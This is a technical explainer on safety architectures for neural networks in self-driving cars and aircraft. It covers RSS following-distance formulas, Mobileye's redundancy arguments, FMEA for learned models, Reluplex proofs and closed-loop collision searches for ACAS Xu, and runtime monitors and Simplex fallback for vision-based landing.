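It is less clear which learned model the CLA runs. NVIDIA's product page places Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and driving actions, on the end-to-end stack. But The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA meant Alpamayo to be a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars, so test results for the full model may not apply to the CLA.

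### Which stack decides

NVIDIA's executives have described the choice between the stacks in two ways. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, who runs the company's driving software, said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a "policy and safety evaluator". TechInformed reported him as saying that when confidence is low, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system". Constellation Research also lists the evaluator as a separate part of the software.

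The two descriptions could lead to different outcomes. Suppose the network confidently plans to drive through a stopped car that only the classical stack has detected. If the car compares both paths against the classical stack's list of obstacles, it will brake. If it switches to the classical stack only when the network is unsure, the network keeps control. The evaluator may combine both methods, as its name suggests, but NVIDIA's public descriptions don't confirm this. They also don't cover how the evaluator measures confidence, which stack's perception it uses, how it weighs comfort against safety, how often the classical stack takes over, or what happens when both plans look unsafe.

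The stacks may also share causes of failure. RoboHorizon reports that both stacks run on a single chip and that the car has no lidar, although Kani says the underlying platform has diverse sensors and redundant hardware. Low sun, for example, could degrade the cameras for both stacks at once.

Kani cites outside assessments, including one by Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor, which named the CLA the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. The relevant categories cover functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. A good result is evidence that those functions work, but it doesn't show which stack was in control or how the car resolves disagreements between the stacks.

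BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has a more explicit rule. In normal driving, it follows a "comfort channel" that combines all its sensors, while individual sensor channels separately calculate safety constraints. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if its current state violates two or more of these constraints. One faulty sensor therefore can't trigger an emergency stop by itself, but an obstacle detected by only one sensor may not trigger one either.

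Setting the threshold for a switch is difficult because two perception systems rarely produce identical results. One might place a bumper at 40 metres and the other at 41. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that many such insignificant differences can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle, reducing the automated system's availability. A looser threshold avoids these stops but misses more real disagreements. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes switching earlier, between AI-based perception and a deterministic alternative, but the AI models used for perception can also give outputs that are inconsistent with each other.

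### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Any such switch needs a definition of "unsafe". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that software can check. It has five rules:

- Don't hit another car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
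- Treat right of way as something other drivers give. A car with priority must still respond to one that fails to yield.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of swerving into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings.

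The rule against hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = max{0, *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)}

The symbols are:

- *d*, the minimum gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper
- *v*, the speed of the rear car
- *u*, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
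- *b*, the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards
- *B*, the hardest braking expected of the front car

The formula describes a bad but plausible sequence. The front car brakes as hard as expected, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before stopping.

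Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8. The gap must be at least

10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

At that speed, 40 metres is a gap of two seconds. Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers learn.

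If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from these requirements that the rear car will never hit the front one, as long as the assumed values hold and the front car doesn't reverse. Each unsafe period starts from a gap that was just large enough, and the required response ends it without contact.

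For oncoming cars, the formula adds both cars' response and braking distances, because both cars keep closing the gap until they stop. It uses a higher braking rate for the car on the wrong side. If both travel at 20 m/s with the response values above, and the wrong-way car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², the minimum gap is about 149 metres.

Sideways distances work similarly. Two cars side by side might each accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s² for 0.5 seconds, then slow their sideways motion to a stop at the same rate. Each moves a quarter of a metre, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin for normal wandering in the lane. A situation counts as dangerous only when the gap is too small both lengthways and sideways. Otherwise, the planner would brake for every car in the next lane.

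The software checks each nearby car separately and applies the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the calculation fast in heavy traffic. Junctions need extra rules because a crossing car can appear to be moving sideways at high speed, even when it is about to stop at its stop line.

RSS is meant to keep an automated car from ever causing a crash and to make it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It can't prevent every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from steering into it. Measures of harm, such as Waymo's injury counts, differ in that they include people hurt in crashes that the robotaxi didn't cause.

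### Safe gaps and passable traffic

The proof depends on the values chosen for response and braking. Changing one value at a time in the 20 m/s example gives these results, with 5-metre cars in a single lane all keeping exactly the minimum gap:

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
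| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If the formula is set to assume that the front car can stop instantly, it treats every moving car as a stationary obstacle. This protects the rear car however hard the front car brakes, but it cuts the lane's capacity by more than a third. Other drivers may also move into a 65-metre gap, forcing the automated car to drop back again.

With the original values, the front car might brake at 10 m/s² when the formula allows for only 8. It stops 5 metres sooner than expected. If the rear car does no more than the formula requires, it hits the front car at about 23 km/h. It could usually avoid the crash by braking harder than 4 m/s², but the proof no longer guarantees this.

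Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help set these values, since they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others. Mobileye gives the example of a residential road lined with parked cars. A self-driving car could go slowly enough to stop for any child who rode out on a fast electric bike, but it would block the street, and no human drives that way. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), the company accepts that its system must fail no more often than human drivers and must eliminate unreasonable risk, and that the developer must be open about where the boundary of reasonable risk lies.

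### When perception misses the car

RSS calculates distances from the output of the car's perception system. If perception misses the car ahead, the formula has no front car to apply to, and the planner can keep its speed without breaking any rule. The proof remains correct, but only for a road without that car.

Smaller perception errors can also make the software accept too short a gap. If the car in front is travelling at 15 m/s but perception reports 20, the true minimum following distance is about 51 metres, while the software accepts 40. If perception reports a car that isn't there, the rule requires the car to brake unnecessarily.

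A late detection leaves the car with less protection, though it may still have time to stop. Suppose perception first reports a stationary car 40 metres ahead, when the formula requires 65. If the self-driving car brakes at the minimum of 4 m/s², it would hit the stationary car at about 51 km/h. At 8 m/s², it would stop about 2 metres short of it.

RSS is therefore most useful for preventing crashes that happen after a correct detection, such as most of DiffusionDrive's crashes in simulation. For missed detections, Mobileye relies on redundant sensing.

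### Primary, guardian and fallback

A car with a camera, a radar and a lidar could brake whenever any of them requests it. This catches the most obstacles, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* notes that it triples the probability of needless braking. If the car follows the majority, it misses an obstacle or brakes needlessly only when at least two of the three systems are wrong.

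Three systems can settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, but each can give a different answer for the position of a lane. Mobileye handles this by giving the systems different jobs. The primary system predicts the lane, and the guardian system checks whether that prediction is valid. The car uses the prediction if it is valid, and otherwise uses the lane predicted by a separate fallback system.

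In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz), Mobileye's chief executive and its technology chief state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². The exact figure is easy to derive. The car uses a wrong lane if

- the primary and the guardian both fail, because the guardian accepts a bad prediction
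- the primary and the fallback fail, because the guardian correctly rejects one bad prediction and the car follows another
- the guardian and the fallback fail, because the guardian rejects a good prediction and the car follows a bad one.

The combination fails if any two of the three systems fail, as in a majority vote, so the probability is 3ε² − 2ε³. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. The arrangement causes the error in the third case, since a car with only the primary would have used the correct lane.

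Shared causes of failure weaken this result, as they would with Waymo's checker. If 0.3 per cent of each system's failures came from a cause that disabled all three, shared failures would be as common as independent double failures. With better systems that fail only once in 10,000 cases, a shared portion of 0.03 per cent would be enough. Heavy snow can degrade several sensors together, and an error in a shared map or in training labels could mislead all three systems.

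Mobileye also uses independence to reduce the testing it needs. *True Redundancy* describes separate models of the surroundings built from different sensors, and argues that validating one fused model would take hundreds of millions of hours of driving data. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), two independent subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours give a combined rate of one failure in 100 million hours, so each can be tested against the 10,000-hour rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their design needs around 100,000 hours of data.

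That amount of data can't establish independence by itself. In 100,000 hours, a subsystem that fails once in 10,000 hours fails about ten times. Suppose the other subsystem works on all ten occasions. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of failures they have in common, *s*, comes from

(1 − *s*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 26 per cent.

If 26 per cent of the failures were shared, the subsystems would fail together about once in 39,000 hours. The data would be consistent with both that rate and once in 100 million hours. Engineers can learn more by testing in snow, glare and other conditions likely to affect both subsystems, but this covers only the shared causes they think of. Mobileye's theorem assumes that the subsystems fail independently, so the low combined rate needs separate evidence.

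### The case for structure and the case against it

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, doubt that a driving system should have this much built-in structure. They argue that hand-written interfaces discard information and that rules fail in scenes their writers didn't foresee. Mobileye and General Motors (GM) argue that added structure prevents rare errors with little loss of flexibility.

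*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) explains the disagreement in terms of bias and variance. Bias is error that arises because a model's form can't fully represent reality, and variance is error from fitting limited data too closely. A list of vehicles, lanes and obstacles adds bias because it leaves things out, but it reduces variance because the system needs far less data to learn from it. Going directly from images to controls removes that bias but requires far more data.

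Mobileye therefore concedes part of its opponents' argument. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) does the same for GM, accepting that a pure end-to-end system has no information bottleneck and that modular systems adapt less well to new areas. Waymo's school-bus recall supports the opponents' complaint about rules, because a rule against blocking buses stopped working as intended after a change elsewhere in the software.

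Mobileye replies that Waymo's driverless service shows the loss from imposing structure can be small enough in practice. Engineers can also add a subsystem that bypasses the readable list, as Mobileye has done with an extra network output that produces control commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this output acceptable as one redundant component, even if it fails fairly often.

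Mobileye's argument about data is that rare failures take too long to remove one at a time. Suppose 1,000 rare situations each cause a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure in a million hours. To reach one in 10 million, Mobileye's target, developers must fix 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars driving an hour a day would at first meet one such failure a day, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate about three years. Their estimate is too low for their own example, because each repair leaves fewer failures to find. The expected time is

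1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days,

or a little over six years.

An end-to-end developer can answer that one new training example may fix many related situations, that simulation can produce rare events on demand, and that a larger fleet finds failures sooner. Mobileye admits that nobody knows how these rare cases are distributed. Its comparison with Tesla is also out of date, because it used public tracking data from 2024 that put FSD at about 300 miles, or roughly 10 hours of driving, between critical interventions. Tesla has released several major versions since.

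Mobileye also objects that a network trained by imitation will reproduce a common mistake, such as a rolling stop, rather than a rarer correct action. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Musk's account of Tesla having to remove rolling stops from its training data. In their view, the hand-written rules have moved into the selection of data, where bugs may be harder to find.

Their objection to feeding all the sensors into one network rests on a small mathematical model in which radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. The network soon learns to use radar and lidar, which are nearly always right. After that, it learns to use the camera mostly from the rare cases in which radar and lidar disagree. If each sensor is wrong once in 1,000 cases, learning to use the camera takes on the order of 1,000 times longer than training on the camera alone. Training a separate system for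 each sensor and taking a majority vote avoids the problem. But the example is artificial, with inputs of plus or minus one, and a developer could train the camera part first, then join it to the rest.

The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz infer from Tesla's display, which shows the cars and lanes around the vehicle, that the network has a second output for detecting them, and that training this output also helps the network drive. For example, an unusual farm vehicle appears beside the road more often than directly ahead, so learning to label it there gives the network more training in recognising it. GM trains its system from the trajectory back to the sensors, which makes it end-to-end in Guan and colleagues' broader sense.

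GM's trajectory generator receives both the list of readable objects and the network's internal features, so information missing from the list can still affect the plan. This answers much of the complaint about lost information. Agarwal also adds guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins. These can still misfire, and he gives no measurements of how often they do.

*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation, with and without a rule-based layer that could replace its trajectory. The layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but increased passive behaviour, such as driving too cautiously, by 29.5 per cent. The most common reasons for a replacement included leaving the drivable surface and running into another road user's predicted path. The results support adding a checker, despite the noticeable increase in caution. They are weaker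 evidence on whether the network itself needs readable parts. The planner-replacement tests on UniAD don't settle that either, because hand-written planners beat UniAD's planner but not every learned one.

### Scoring the failures of a learned model

Whichever design engineers choose, they need to work out how it can fail before it reaches the road. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, they list the ways each component can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first. Fault-tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

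Both methods fit poorly with a large neural network, which can drift into error without any component breaking. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) adapts them for such models. The team, all from NVIDIA, used a reference design assembled from published research models, including one of Wayve's. They examined individual parts of the network, such as the image encoder, the trajectory planner and the denoiser, which turns noisy internal data into a prediction of the scene. They also matched standard terms to AI failures, so that "incorrect value" can cover a hallucinated object.

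One of the two highest-scoring rows concerns quantisation, in which developers store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on a car's computer. The loss of precision could make the denoiser produce a phantom pedestrian on a motorway. The team scored this as follows:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a monitor | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
| With a monitor | 9 | 7 | 1 | 63 |

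Severity is high because the car might make an emergency manoeuvre for an obstacle that isn't there. The proposed remedy is a "policy monitor" that estimates the quantised model's uncertainty. This changes only the detection score, because it doesn't make phantom obstacles rarer or the manoeuvre less dangerous.

The improvement comes from expert judgement, and the team did not test the monitor. All eight failures in the table end with a detection score of 1, the best possible. If the monitor improved detection only from 4 to 3, the risk number would be 189. NHTSA's findings about Tesla's glare monitor show why a perfect score needs evidence. The scoring for outdated training data is also hard to justify. The remedy is to keep collecting new examples and retraining, which should make failures less frequent, yet the team lowered the detection score and left occurrence unchanged.

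The risk numbers can also put failures in a questionable order. A physically impossible manoeuvre, such as a 90-degree turn at motorway speed, has a severity of 10 but a risk number of only 150, so it ranks below the phantom pedestrian even though its worst outcome is graded as more serious.

Pitale and colleagues' revised design resembles Huang's description of the CLA, but they present it as a reference architecture, not the car's actual software. A policy monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, and a safety evaluator checks trajectories against rules and physics. An arbitrator then selects the highest-confidence trajectory that passes both. The team warns that these checks take computing time. In the RSS example, a delay of 0.1 seconds would add about 3 metres to the minimum gap.

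In the fault tree, a bad plan causes harm only if the safeguards also miss it. How much protection this gives depends on the failure. The safety evaluator can reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed whatever the cameras show, because no car can make that turn. Braking hard for a phantom pedestrian is physically possible, so the evaluator would allow it, and the car would depend on the policy monitor to detect that the pedestrian isn't real.

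## Neural networks in aircraft: proofs for collision avoidance, monitors for landing

In aircraft collision avoidance, a small neural network takes a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and outputs one of five turn advisories. Engineers can write some requirements for such a network as formulas and prove that they hold for every possible input. In vision-based landing, the network has to find the runway in a camera image. Nobody can write a formula for which images contain a runway, so developers rely on runtime monitors.

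### A table too large for the aircraft

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The developers of its planned successor, ACAS X, treated encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes and calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also issues turn advisories.

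The results of that calculation form a lookup table. The raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even after developers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the table for turns exceeded 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Seven values describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each network handles one of nine time values and one of five previous advisories. It takes the other five values as input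 and scores every possible advisory: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Other equipment turns the sensor signals into distances and angles before they reach these networks, so the networks are not end-to-end in the way a camera-based driving network is. Each has only five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, which makes it small enough for a proof to be feasible.

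### How a solver rules out an advisory

Suppose engineers want to show that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. Tests can't cover every such input, even if they cover millions. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches that region for a counterexample, which is an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score and so makes it the network's output. If Reluplex finds one, the property is false and the engineers have the exact input that violates it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

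The networks combine two operations, weighted sums and ReLU. Weighted sums are linear, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. ReLU, defined as max(0, *x*), replaces negative values with zero. Simplex can't handle the bend at zero, but each node is either "on" and passes its value through or "off" and outputs zero. Once a solver fixes every node as on or off, the whole problem is linear. However, 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try.

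A toy network shows how a solver can avoid most of that work. Let *x* be the distance to an intruder in miles, and let the region be 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1. The network has two hidden nodes:

*p* = max(0, 2 − *x*) and *q* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*).

The score for "clear of conflict" is *p*, and the score for a turn is *q* + 0.6. "Clear of conflict" can win only if *p* ≤ *q* + 0.6.

1. In this region, 2 − *x* lies between 1 and 2. The first node is therefore always on, and *p* = 2 − *x*.
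2. The value 1 − 2*x* lies between −1 and 1, so the second node may be on or off. The solver has to try both.
3. If the node is on, "clear of conflict" wins only if 2 − *x* ≤ 1.6 − 2*x*, which means *x* ≤ −0.4. That is outside the region.
4. If the node is off, it wins only if 2 − *x* ≤ 0.6, which means *x* ≥ 1.4. That is outside the region too.

No input from 0 to 1 can produce the forbidden advisory, and the proof needed two cases instead of four. Reluplex avoids more cases by delaying such splits. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules, fixes the violations one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only after five repairs to that node. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled all the rest.

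Some of their results were:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
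| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The two straight-ahead properties took about 11 hours of computing, and the one about distant intruders took four and a half days. The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. One technical weakness of the proofs is that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that this makes its answers fully certain.

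### Correct advisories that still end in a collision

Each of these properties covers one advisory at one moment. In flight, the system issues a new advisory every second while both aircraft keep moving, and a series of individually sensible turns can still lead to a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety proof must account for how the aircraft move. Open-loop and closed-loop tests of a driving planner differ in the same way.

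Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof under generous assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. The method works backwards:

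1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions and discard any for which they would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, which rules out the collision, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active. In that case, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

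The method rounds each position, speed and heading to a grid before running the network, which keeps the third step finite. A proof therefore applies only to a system that does the same rounding in flight. Bak and Tran could confirm a collision more easily, by replaying the path with the original networks.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A rule requiring a turn would not have prevented this. In another case, a tail chase, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the networks turned it back. This error of commission is serious because the aircraft might have been safe without a collision-avoidance system. A third collision followed a sudden change from "weak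 left" to "strong right" when the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety, and found that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. When they extended the range down to 950 feet per second, they found a collision in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

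Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, each batch averaged 0.07 collisions, or about one in 21 million encounters. The fastest aircraft to collide in any of those simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, so the 150 million encounters gave no indication of the collision at 964 feet per second.

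Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces the total number of near-collisions in simulation. That total can fall even if the system itself causes some collisions, as with aggregate crash rates for cars.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Collisions like these may come from the table itself or from errors in compressing it. Developers can remove the compression errors with what Christensen and colleagues call a safety net, which stores the table entries on which the network and the table disagree. In flight, the system looks for the current situation among those entries and uses the table's advisory if it finds a match, or the network's if it doesn't.

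An earlier version of this design divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check that the network matched the table throughout each box. Any box the solvers couldn't confirm went into the safety net. The check covered only aircraft at the same altitude with one fixed pair of speeds.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues tested two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Instead of using the solvers, they compared the networks with the tables at every grid point. The turning system has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and the vertical system has 9 networks with about 4 million each. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data, and the safety net stored the rest. This made the turning system almost a thousand times smaller than its table and the vertical system more than ten times smaller.

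The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is acceptable here because the networks only have to reproduce a finite table, so the data contain every case that matters. Normally it would be a serious mistake because it hides poor performance on new cases. Even with a bad network, the combined system would be correct, but it would need a larger safety net.

The new guarantee holds only at the grid points. The turning system uses 41 values for the direction of the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 10,000 feet, neighbouring points are about 1,570 feet apart. That is about three times the 500 feet that counts as a near-collision. A real intruder will usually be between grid points, so the system also needs a proved rule for those positions, such as rounding to the nearest point or the older box method.

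Agreement with the table also does not prove that the table prevents collisions. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while most collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The specifications for the real systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified tables, so the memory savings may not carry over.

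### Why a runway has no formula

The solver and the safety net both need a statement of the right answer. In collision avoidance, this is an inequality between two scores or an entry in a table. For a landing camera, it would be a rule that gives the runway's position for any possible array of pixels, and engineers use a network because they can't write that rule.

A solver can still prove local robustness, which means that no change to the inputs up to a given size alters the network's answer. Katz and colleagues tested this for five inputs to one of the collision-avoidance networks. For one input, they found a change within 0.05 that altered the advisory, but proved that no change within 0.025 could. An equivalent proof for a landing photograph would cover slight variations on that photograph, but not an unfamiliar airport or a bank of fog, which change the pixels far more.

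### Three monitors on a landing camera

Developers can instead try to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor together on a network that draws a box around the runway:

- The operational-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is where the system is meant to work. It must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set limits on its approach path, roll, pitch and yaw. These are fixed rules that engineers can verify, and the position and angles would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, independently of the camera.
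- The unfamiliar-input monitor measures the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, the amount of detail) of each image. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-output monitor looks at the network's internal values just before it produces a box. It rejects the result if they fall outside the ranges that accompanied correct boxes in training.

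The first two can reject an image before the network runs, and the third acts afterwards. The team trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a box where there was none, or drew one that overlapped too little with the true position. They then calculated three measures, each as a share of all images:

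- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the result.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the result.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the result anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, because the monitor either catches an error or misses it. The results were:

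| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model output | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Operational domain and unfamiliar input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Operational domain and model output | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

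The network gets 202 of 1,000 images wrong. With the operational-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors, 127 of those errors remain, but the system also discards 275 correct results. Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors catch largely different errors, since the gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. All three monitors together catch about half of the errors.

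The operational-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors together do little better than random rejection. They reject 349 images in 1,000 and leave 127 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would leave about 131. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2 to 19.5 per cent. The model-output monitor is more selective. About 38 per cent of the images it rejects are errors, compared with about 21 per cent for the unfamiliar-input monitor. Replacing the unfamiliar-input monitor with the model-output monitor gives the same residual hazard of 0.127 and keeps 72 more good results in every 1,000.

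The measures also don't account for severity. A box that is slightly too large counts the same as one drawn on a motorway beside the airport, although the second could do far more harm if the aircraft followed it. The team treated each image separately, so the figures don't show how often errors persist through a whole approach. A single bad image may be harmless, but the same mistake repeated for ten seconds could lead the aircraft away from the runway.

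### Fog, blur and noise

The unfamiliar-input monitor looks much better on the task it was built for. Dario and colleagues added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three levels. They left the position data unchanged, so the operational-domain monitor could not detect the difference. The table shows some of the results for the other two:

| Corruption | Error rate, no monitor | Unfamiliar input: residual hazard | Unfamiliar input: availability cost | Model output: residual hazard | Model output: availability cost |
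|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

When images are noisy, the unfamiliar-input monitor eliminates the hazard by rejecting almost all of them. This is sensible under heavy noise, because the network is wrong four times out of five, but under light noise the network is still right two times out of three, and the aircraft loses those correct results. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare, but it is acceptable only if the aircraft has another way to land or enough fuel to go elsewhere.

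Medium frosted blur exposes the opposite weakness, nearly doubling the error rate compared with clean images while the monitor misses about 85 per cent of the errors. This is probably because the blur has too little effect on the four image properties the monitor measures. The model-output monitor does poorly with most corruptions. It reads values inside the network, and the noise that causes the network's errors also distorts those values, a common-cause failure. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors currently reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

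### Switching while recovery is still possible

When a monitor rejects an image, the aircraft is still descending, so something else has to take over. The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to arrange this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend it for learned controllers in vehicles, drones and robots. It has four parts:

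- an untrusted controller that performs well, such as a learned landing system
- a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as one that aborts the landing and climbs away
- a monitor that watches for danger
- a switch that hands control to the simple controller.

Engineers have to prove that the simple controller can keep the aircraft safe starting from any state in a certain set, called the recoverable set, and that the switch always happens inside that set. They don't have to verify the learned controller. NVIDIA's classical driving stack has a similar role, but Simplex depends on a proof about the fallback. Simplex also replaces the learned controller completely, whereas a safety filter only adjusts its commands.

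Timing is the hard part. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives the condition: whatever happens during the delay before the switch takes effect, the system must still be in the recoverable set at the end of it. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 4 m/s. Three seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the moment the climb controller takes effect, and the aircraft then slows its descent by 1 m/s every second. Before it stops descending, it loses

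4 × 3 + 4² / (2 × 1) = 20 metres.

If the aircraft must stay at least 10 metres above the ground, the process has to start by 30 metres. Starting at 25 metres would be too late, even with a perfect monitor.

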